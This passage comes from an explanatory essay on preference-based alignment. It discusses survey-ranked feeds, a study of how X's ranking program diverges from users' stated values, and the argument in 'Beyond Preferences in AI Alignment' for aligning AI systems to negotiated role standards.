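Asking people what they want to see is one way to distinguish these cases. Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and less hostility to the other side, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. People may also say they want serious news because it sounds better than wanting gossip. Ranking posts by survey answers therefore makes a normative assumption too, that people know what they want when they stop to think and will say so. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, experts from seven platforms agreed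 that many of them had already built predictions of survey answers into their rankings, and that using such answers can help keep users.

More recent evidence suggests that it matters a great deal which behaviour a program learns from. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked people how important values such as tradition, caring and protecting nature were to them, and used a language model to judge which values each post expressed. For each person, they compared the ranking of values from the survey with the ranking from the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and −1 that they were opposite.

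| What the researchers compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | | | 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking program promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 | |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 | |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 | |

People mostly followed, liked and reposted things that matched their values, but often replied to posts to argue with them. Replies were 6.8 per cent of the engagement the researchers recorded, but according to code Twitter published in 2023, its program could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement counted as much as a like, replies at that weight would have about twice as much influence as all the rest combined. A program that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest will show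 the user more posts that make them angry.

Epstein and colleagues have not shown that this is the cause. The correlations are weak, only 149 people supplied records of their likes, reposts and replies, and nobody has yet tested the explanation with an experiment. When the researchers repeated the study, the ranking program slightly favoured Republicans' values (0.04) but still went against Democrats' (−0.20). Even so, looking only at replies would have led to a very different conclusion about what these people care about than looking only at reposts. More behaviour of the same kind would not have corrected the error. The researchers noticed it because they had also asked people about their values.

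### Aiming at something other than preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that designers should not try to align AI systems with people's preferences at all. They think a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean when they call something kind, fair or dignified. They also doubt that people can always rank their options. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may think neither is better, but also not think they are equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number.

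They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We judge human professionals in a similar way. A pharmacist who refuses to sell someone a dangerous dose doesn't first work out how much the customer wants it. On this view, the raters who preferred the long answer about painkillers were judging by the wrong standard, and the company should have told them to check the dose. Simon's gym could have a rule to remind members before renewing an unused membership, and nobody would need to know which planner he uses.

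This partly avoids the circularity objection, because a standard doesn't have to be inferred from the behaviour it is used to judge. It works best where people already agree on what a good pharmacist or a fair contract is. It helps less with Kim's cake, because a good assistant respects people's choices and also helps them keep their promises to themselves, and these standards conflict when she reaches for the second slice. The people who negotiate the standards also have to say what they want from them, and like raters, they can be mistaken, impatient or eager to please. But they can discuss their reasons and change the standard when it turns out badly, whereas a reward model receives only each rater's chosen answer.
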